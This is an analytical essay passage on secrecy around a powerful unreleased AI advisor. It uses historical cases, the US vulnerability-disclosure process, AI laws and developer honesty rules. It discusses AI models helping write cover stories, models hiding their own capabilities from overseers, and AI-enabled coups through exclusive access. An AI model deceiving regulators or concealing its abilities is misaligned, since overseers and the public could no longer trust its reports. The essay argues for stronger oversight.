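Misleading someone without lying falls between holding back and lying. Many people feel that it is better than lying, but the philosopher Jennifer Saul doubted this. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday and knows that he has since died, but answers that he was happy and healthy yesterday. It is hard to see why this is morally better than saying "He's fine." Saul's argument counts against an overseer who arranges for a human team to rediscover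 an AI's finding and then feels honest because every sentence in the report is true.

Silence differs in practice from both kinds of deception, though. People who hear "we can't tell you how we know" can allow for that by asking for more evidence or taking easy precautions, but if they are given a false source, they will judge the information by the wrong standard. Some British officials, for example, discounted Ultra because they thought it came from spies, which would have been sensible if it had.

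Bok's test for a lie was whether one could defend it in public to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. Nobody can defend a cover story in public while it still has to work, so she proposed debating the practice in advance instead of the particular lie. Drivers, for example, can know that the police use unmarked cars without knowing which cars. The political theorist Dennis Thompson similarly argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep a policy secret only if the decision to allow that kind of secrecy was itself public. A country could openly decide that its agencies may disguise the source of an AI's warnings, and for how long. This would make rivals a little more suspicious of every lucky discovery, which is a real drawback, but a small one if they already suspect such disguises.

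### Enemies, courts, allies and citizens

Soldiers may deceive an enemy in ways that would be wrong almost anywhere else. The laws of war permit ruses such as decoys, mock operations and false information. They forbid perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to attack, because such tricks would lead soldiers to stop sparing people who really were surrendering. A staged reconnaissance flight is a ruse. The enemy has no claim to the truth and knows that its opponent may deceive it.

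A court is entitled to the truth about where evidence came from, because a trial is supposed to test it. Parallel construction is wrong mainly because it hides the real source from that test, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Prosecutors can drop the case instead of deceiving the court. The argument that deception will save lives later is weak when the alternative is one fewer conviction.

Allies fall somewhere in between. Britain gave Moscow true warnings but lied about their sources, which helped the Soviets more than silence would have. An ally who discovers the lie may still wonder what else was false.

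A lie meant for an enemy rarely reaches only the enemy. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States announced that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, waited for the story to spread and then revealed that he had the pilot alive. By then the story was deceiving Americans and their allies but not the Soviets. An overseer who tells the public a story meant for a hostile state also risks deceiving the public but not that state. Citizens can't judge how well a government or company has used its AI if they don't know that it has.

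### Whether the AI may help write the cover story

A commander who needed a cover story had to rely on other people to carry it out, and some of them might have objected. An AI advisor could itself write the story, unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, even to be kind, or create false impressions with technically true statements, though it may decline to reveal something. These rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing fiction or arguing one side of a debate doesn't break them. Whether Claude should help somebody else deceive depends instead on the likely harm and benefit. Claude could therefore draft an anonymous warning, and might help plan a ruse, but it could not tell a hospital that a human had found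 the flaw.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct its models not to mislead users by default, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, although a model may keep some instructions confidential. Both companies' honesty rules mainly protect the person talking to the model. A cover story usually harms people outside the conversation, such as a defendant or a regulator, who must rely on the companies' rules about harm instead.

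Anthropic's constitution addresses the overseer's problem more directly in its discussion of power. It asks Claude to judge whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to real checks, and whether it is exercised openly or through "concealment and misdirection". It also says Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but does not similarly treat concealment as a warning sign.

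Concealment can be a sign of wrongdoing but not proof of it, since the Oslo police concealed something too. Their silence was acceptable because it protected the man they were talking to and gave nobody new power over him. A developer that hides its model's abilities from the regulator meant to check them doesn't protect the regulator and gains power over it. A model that helped would also be practising how to hide its abilities, the skill its overseers least want it to have, because they too depend on its honesty about what it can do.

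An AI advisor could reasonably help its overseer warn someone without naming the source, or look for a second way to establish a fact, one that others can check. It should refuse to write a false account for a court or a regulator. But the overseer trains the advisor and can change its rules. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its generally available Claude models and noted that some specialised models don't fully fit it. It may not fully fit the models that nobody outside the company can use, which are the ones the company would most likely need a cover story for.

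## Who decides, and who can check

Patients in a hospital with faulty software could say whether they accept being put at risk to protect someone else's secret. Independent engineers could say whether a repair would look suspicious, and a judge could decide whether the law allows staying silent. But an overseer can't ask any of them without revealing what it wants to hide. It will usually consult only people who already know the secret, and most of them found it, use it or hope to gain from it.

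In the Second World War this problem lasted a few years. An American codebreaking programme now known as Venona faced it for 37 years, mostly in peacetime.

### Venona

In 1943 the US Army began trying to read telegrams that Soviet representatives in America had sent to Moscow. The Soviets had relied on one-time pads since 1927, but Moscow had broken the rule against using a pad twice. History News Network suggests that the rule must have seemed too fussy to follow while the Germans were at Stalingrad. By 1946 the Army was reading parts of the telegrams, which referred to Soviet agents in America by cover names.

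The law barred the Army from police work, so it shared the decrypts with the FBI. According to Hatch (2022), the FBI had to agree never to reveal that the Army had solved the messages, and never to use them in court. Investigators therefore had to find other evidence, as police do in parallel construction, or drop the case. The decrypts led the FBI to Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Hall admitted nothing, and prosecutors never charged him.

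Secrecy may not have been the only reason for keeping the decrypts out of court. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* calls secrecy a cover story and cites a 1956 FBI report. In that report, the FBI did worry about alerting Moscow, but also that judges might reject the decrypts as hearsay, and that gaps and cover names made it hard to prove people's identities. Both reasons were probably real. But while the decrypts stayed secret, no defence lawyer could test them, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were protecting a strong source or hiding a weak one.

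Officials may not have told even President Harry Truman about Venona. *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), by the CIA's deputy historian, Michael Warner, describes an FBI memo from October 1949. According to the memo, Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the military's codebreaking agency, wanted to tell the president and the director of the CIA. General Carter Clarke, a subordinate, "vehemently disagreed". General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would take personal responsibility for telling the president if the contents required it. The Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* adds that Bradley wanted the FBI to keep the CIA's director from finding out.

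Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded from this memo that Truman was never told. But Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists then found in the same batch of files that the FBI had sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" report in October 1950 that Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, had been a Soviet spy. Warner still thinks Truman probably never learned of the decrypts. Nobody has found the report in Truman's papers, and it arrived in the weeks before an election, an attempt on Truman's life and China's entry into the Korean War.

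Even if Truman read the report, the paraphrase would have hidden that it came from Moscow's own telegrams. The FBI had been sending allegations about White since 1945, and Truman had dismissed them because they came from former communists, two of whom he privately called "a crook and a louse". Like the British officials who discounted "Boniface", he had no way to know that this report had a better source.

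Moynihan chaired a congressional commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997. *Secrecy*, the historical appendix to its report, uses the Venona codebreaking programme to show how secrecy can give officials "power without responsibility". The CIA did not hear about Venona until 1952. That delay had a good reason, since the decrypts showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated the wartime agency many people saw as the CIA's predecessor. But Moscow had learned of the programme early from a spy inside the codebreaking agency, so the secrecy kept Venona from American courts and voters for decades after the Soviets knew about it.

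The appendix quotes Warner and Robert Louis Benson, who edited the official collection of Venona documents, on the harm this did. Without reliable evidence, anti-communists suspected that known spies were still at large, while their critics suspected that the government was framing people. Benson and Warner still thought continued secrecy "not illogical" during the Korean War. They have a point, because Moscow may not have known exactly which messages the Americans could read. That argument was much weaker by 1980, when the programme ended, but the NSA released the decrypts only in 1995 and 1996.

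The commission also found that very little law governed American government secrecy. Executive orders let about 5,300 officials declare information secret, and about three million other people in government and industry could extend that secrecy to new documents. The commission proposed that secrecy lapse after ten years unless an agency renewed it for a current reason.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

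The United States has a standing procedure for a decision very close to the AI overseer's. When an agency learns of a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether the government tells the maker or keeps the flaw for spying, police work or military operations. ("Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies.) The government created it in 2010. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

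1. The agency sends a description of the flaw to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, their representatives on a review board vote. An agency can appeal.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out.
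5. If the board keeps the flaw, it looks at the decision again every year. If the government learns that criminals or a hostile state are exploiting the flaw, the members have one business day to reconsider.

The board can also choose something in between. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or tell the maker by unspecified "indirect means", which seems to allow a cover story.

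The members include the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. Some mainly defend computers and others mainly break into them, so defenders do get a vote. But every member is part of the government, and none is there solely to represent hospitals or other users.

Under the U.S. government's revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should by default disclose a security flaw unless they can show an "overriding interest" in using it. The charter lists questions for the board to consider, including how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how much damage they could do with it. The board also considers how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work, whether there is another way to get the same result,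 and whether disclosure would reveal intelligence sources or methods. It also considers how companies and allied governments would react if they learned what the agency had known.

These questions are sensible, but they don't include a way to weigh the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge how dangerous a flaw is, because it can't see everywhere its code is used, including in medical devices and banking machines.

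The board doesn't review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a similar understanding. The agency only has to report the exemption to the chair and tell the other members how many exemptions it has claimed. An agency that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason to buy flaws instead of looking for them. The exemption might also cover flaws that an AI company sold to the government under such an agreement.

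The director of national intelligence must send Congress's intelligence committees a secret report every year, with a public appendix. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the first to become public, fits on one page. It says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 have been fixed.

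The page omits the number of flaws the government kept. Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. If that held for the 29 new ones, they kept about three at most. But the figure excludes the exempt flaws, and every flaw counts equally, so disclosing nine obscure flaws and keeping one in Windows would count as 90 percent.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on one of the committees, told Zero Day that even the secret reports don't allow proper oversight. The public also can't tell how often the agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them. Only the reporting duty is law, so a president can change the rest, including the default, and only has to tell the committees.

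A written procedure also doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that from 2010 to 2013 the NSA was reviewing the software flaws it knew about internally, and the other agencies were not properly involved. The public didn't know the process existed until 2014, so nobody outside the government could ask why it wasn't working.

### EternalBlue

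A flaw in Microsoft Windows from those years did enormous damage. The NSA had built a hacking tool called EternalBlue around it. According to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), the tool was so good at breaking into networks, and the flaw so dangerous, that people at the agency considered telling Microsoft about the flaw, but they kept using the tool.

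Then somebody stole the tool, and the NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online the following month. On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files and demanded payment. Fortune (2017) reported infected computers in at least 150 countries, and the victims included hospitals. In June the NotPetya attack used the same flaw.

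In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the American military losing some of its Tomahawk missiles. Smith wanted governments to report every flaw they found. But the comparison leaves out that Microsoft had written the faulty code. Microsoft had also released a patch two months before WannaCry struck, and many people hadn't installed it. An earlier warning would have given them years to install it, though some would still have been running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

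Outsiders can't weigh this damage against the NSA's gains, which are secret and may have been large. But American agencies and hospitals ran the same software as the NSA's targets, which should have counted heavily against keeping the flaw for more than five years. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* reasons that the agency probably found the flaw after 2010, when the review process already existed on paper. If so, during the first years it kept the flaw, the NSA was both using the tool and the only agency reviewing that decision.

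The NSA seems to have worried about the right danger but still waited too long. A thief exposed the tool, rather than the NSA's own use of it, and an AI model's weights could be stolen too. The theft also led to strangers losing their files, and Axelrod and Iliev's formula leaves out such losses to outsiders.

### A process built for dozens of flaws

Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that AI is about to find so many flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep secret. Jason Healey is a scholar at Columbia University and has also worked on cybersecurity in government. Daniel is the former White House adviser who described the process's early failures.

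Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. In July, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly update. At its 2023 rate, the equities process would take about 16 years to disclose 622 flaws. The board could handle the easy cases by rule, but a five-day consultation among a dozen agencies can't work for hundreds of hard ones.

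The yearly review is also too slow. A 2017 RAND study cited in Zero Day found that a set of flaws available to the government generally lasted seven years or more before someone disclosed or accidentally removed them. If half of all secret flaws last seven years, about 9 percent would be found between one yearly review and the next. If AI cut those seven years to seven months, about 70 percent would be found, possibly by attackers.

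Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, raises the possibility that defenders will use AI to find and repair many of the flaws that governments depend on. That would weaken the case for keeping any flaws secret, but an agency with only a few left might guard them more closely.

In July the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a joint programme with industry to find and fix security flaws (FDD, *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Gold Eagle does not settle what happens when an agency would rather leave a flaw unrepaired.

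A larger gap is that the equities process covers only flaws the government knows about. An AI company may now know of more unpatched flaws than any agency does, and no board reviews what the company does with them. Rapid7, a security firm, has called for the process to be updated and for AI companies to disclose their models' capabilities in a standard form.

### What developers must tell the authorities

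California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest in regulating unreleased models. It applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public can't request these reports.

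The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. A company that finds a flaw in hospital software and keeps quiet may not have assessed any such risk. So California may learn that a company has a dangerous model without learning what the model has found or that the company decided to do nothing about it.

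New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version she agreed with the legislature closely follows California's law. It creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it. The act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. But under its preamble, a model doesn't count as released if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exception covers its secret advisor.

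An employee might report a danger even when the company has no duty to. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But it covers only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Leaving someone else's flaw unrepaired may not break any law. New York's general law is broader, because it also covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In Europe, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026. None of these laws makes it safe to give a newspaper classified information.

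Outside researchers could expose a bad decision by finding the same flaw themselves, but they may stop looking if they fear prosecution. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) looked at ten state bills on advanced AI and found that none explicitly protects people who use AI to look for flaws in good faith.

### Exclusive access and unpublished reviews

Secrecy also affects who gets to use a powerful AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a small group, or even one person, could seize a country by using AI systems that surpass top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. One danger they describe is exclusive access, where executives or officials keep the best systems for themselves and cite security or productivity as the reason. An honest overseer would give the same reasons for keeping an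 advisor secret.

In the past, anyone seizing power needed soldiers and civil servants, some of whom might refuse. Even Bletchley relied on thousands of people keeping its secret. A leader whose AI systems did the work would need far fewer people, and Davidson and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer who might blow the whistle. Exclusive access could arise earlier than their other two dangers, AI workforces loyal to one leader and AI systems with hidden loyalties, because those require governments or armies to deploy AI first.

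The paper, published in April 2025, doesn't estimate the probability of a coup, and it concerns systems far more capable than those that existed then. Its argument about incentives is more persuasive. A group that had come to depend on a secret advisor would have reasons to hide it that had nothing to do with foreign enemies.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their models can do and how the developers use their computers, and to share the capabilities themselves with several independent groups. They also want security that would stop even senior executives from misusing a model. These aims conflict to some extent, because sharing a model more widely makes it easier to steal. But a reviewer can read a record of what a model found without having a copy of the model, and the record would be enough to judge most decisions to withhold.

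In the United States, intelligence officials do some of the checking. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and a classified benchmark for the most capable ones, according to the Disclose.io newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the scheme and that its deputy director did not say which companies take part. VandeHei, who reported that the administration had quietly rejected some unreleased models, compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime".

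There is a good case for involving the NSA. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills to test the best models for hacking and codebreaking, and publishing detailed results could show attackers what to try. But unpublished reviews have three weaknesses. The NSA might want to keep a model off the market because it would find flaws the agency uses to spy. A company that the government treated unfairly might not want to complain, because it will need the NSA's approval again. And the public can't tell whether the company stopped using a rejected model or just kept it in-house, where it could still serve as a secret advisor.

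All this rests on one journalist's unnamed sources. The reviews may be careful and fair, and the government could make that easier to believe without helping attackers. It could publish its criteria, the number of models it reviewed and rejected, and a way to appeal, as it has partly done for software flaws.

### Checking without exposure

Several kinds of check let someone review a decision to withhold information without making it public. Suppose again that an overseer's unreleased model has found a flaw in hospital software, and the overseer decides not to report it yet.

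Outside reviewers with security clearances, such as a retired judge, a hospital engineer and a cryptographer, could check the decision. They could ask whether a repair would reveal what the model can do and whether anyone had looked for a cover story. Each new person might leak the secret. A few reviewers would have added almost nothing to that risk at Bletchley, where thousands of people worked, but they would add more to a project that only twenty people know about.

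In the Venona case, Bradley decided what the president needed to know. An overseer could similarly choose which decisions to send for review, and reviewers can't catch problems in decisions they never see. They should therefore be able to search the model's outputs themselves and examine a random sample. Somebody other than the overseer should appoint them, because reviewers who depend on the overseer for access may hesitate to annoy it. They also need someone they can report to if the overseer ignores them.

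The overseer could also write down its reasons when it decides, as Directive 191 requires of an agency that chooses not to warn someone. The most useful record would contain estimates that people can check later. If the overseer estimates a 10 percent chance that an attacker will find the hospital flaw within a year, one attack is little evidence that the estimate was wrong. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 flaws and attackers find 30 of them within a year, its estimates were far too low.

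Written reasons can't reveal a motive the writer leaves out. They also don't cover decisions that nobody recognises as decisions, such as never asking the model to check hospital software. And an embarrassed organisation can destroy its files.

If a decision to stay silent has an expiry date, it lapses unless someone renews it. The yearly review of software flaws works roughly like this, and it accounted for ten of the 39 disclosures in 2023. A year is too long for an AI lead that may last only months, so the overseer might have to decide every 30 days whether to keep the flaw from the hospitals. The flaw shouldn't be published automatically when the time runs out, because the hospitals might still have no repair. The decision could instead pass to a regulator, who would start by assuming that the hospitals should know.

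Expiry dates don't protect patients who are harmed before the date arrives, and busy officials may renew everything without reading it. Requiring a different person to approve each renewal would help a little.

Hash commitments let people prove later what they knew and when. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document. An overseer can publish the hash today and the document next year, and anyone can then run the same function on the document to confirm that the hashes match.

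When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it published 14 fingerprints, each 56 characters long, of documents about software flaws that it could not yet describe safely, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed*. Its policy allowed up to 135 days between telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing the details. Anthropic also said it had found thousands of flaws, but Sonatype, which sells security software, pointed out that outsiders could confirm very few of them at the time. Fourteen fingerprints could not prove thousands of findings unless each document covered hundreds. Anthropic's later public ledger, with thousands of reports to maintainers, was much better evidence.

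The overseer could use the same method when it decides to withhold, publishing a fingerprint of its written reasons that day so that it couldn't improve them after a disaster. For the encryption weaknesses, a fingerprint from the day of each discovery would eventually let people work out how long the public had waited for a warning.

If the fingerprinted document says only "1024-bit RSA is weak", an outsider can run the function on likely sentences until one matches, so the author should add a long string of random characters and keep that string secret until the end. The timing can also give something away, because rivals will wonder why a company suddenly published a fingerprint. The company could publish one every day, using a meaningless document when it has nothing to record.

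Hash commitments can't show that a document is true or that its author learned the contents only that day. A forecaster can also publish fingerprints for two opposite predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the overseer would have to eventually reveal the document behind every fingerprint, including the embarrassing ones. It should also leave a copy of each document with a court or another outside body, so that it can't claim to have lost the ones it doesn't want to reveal.
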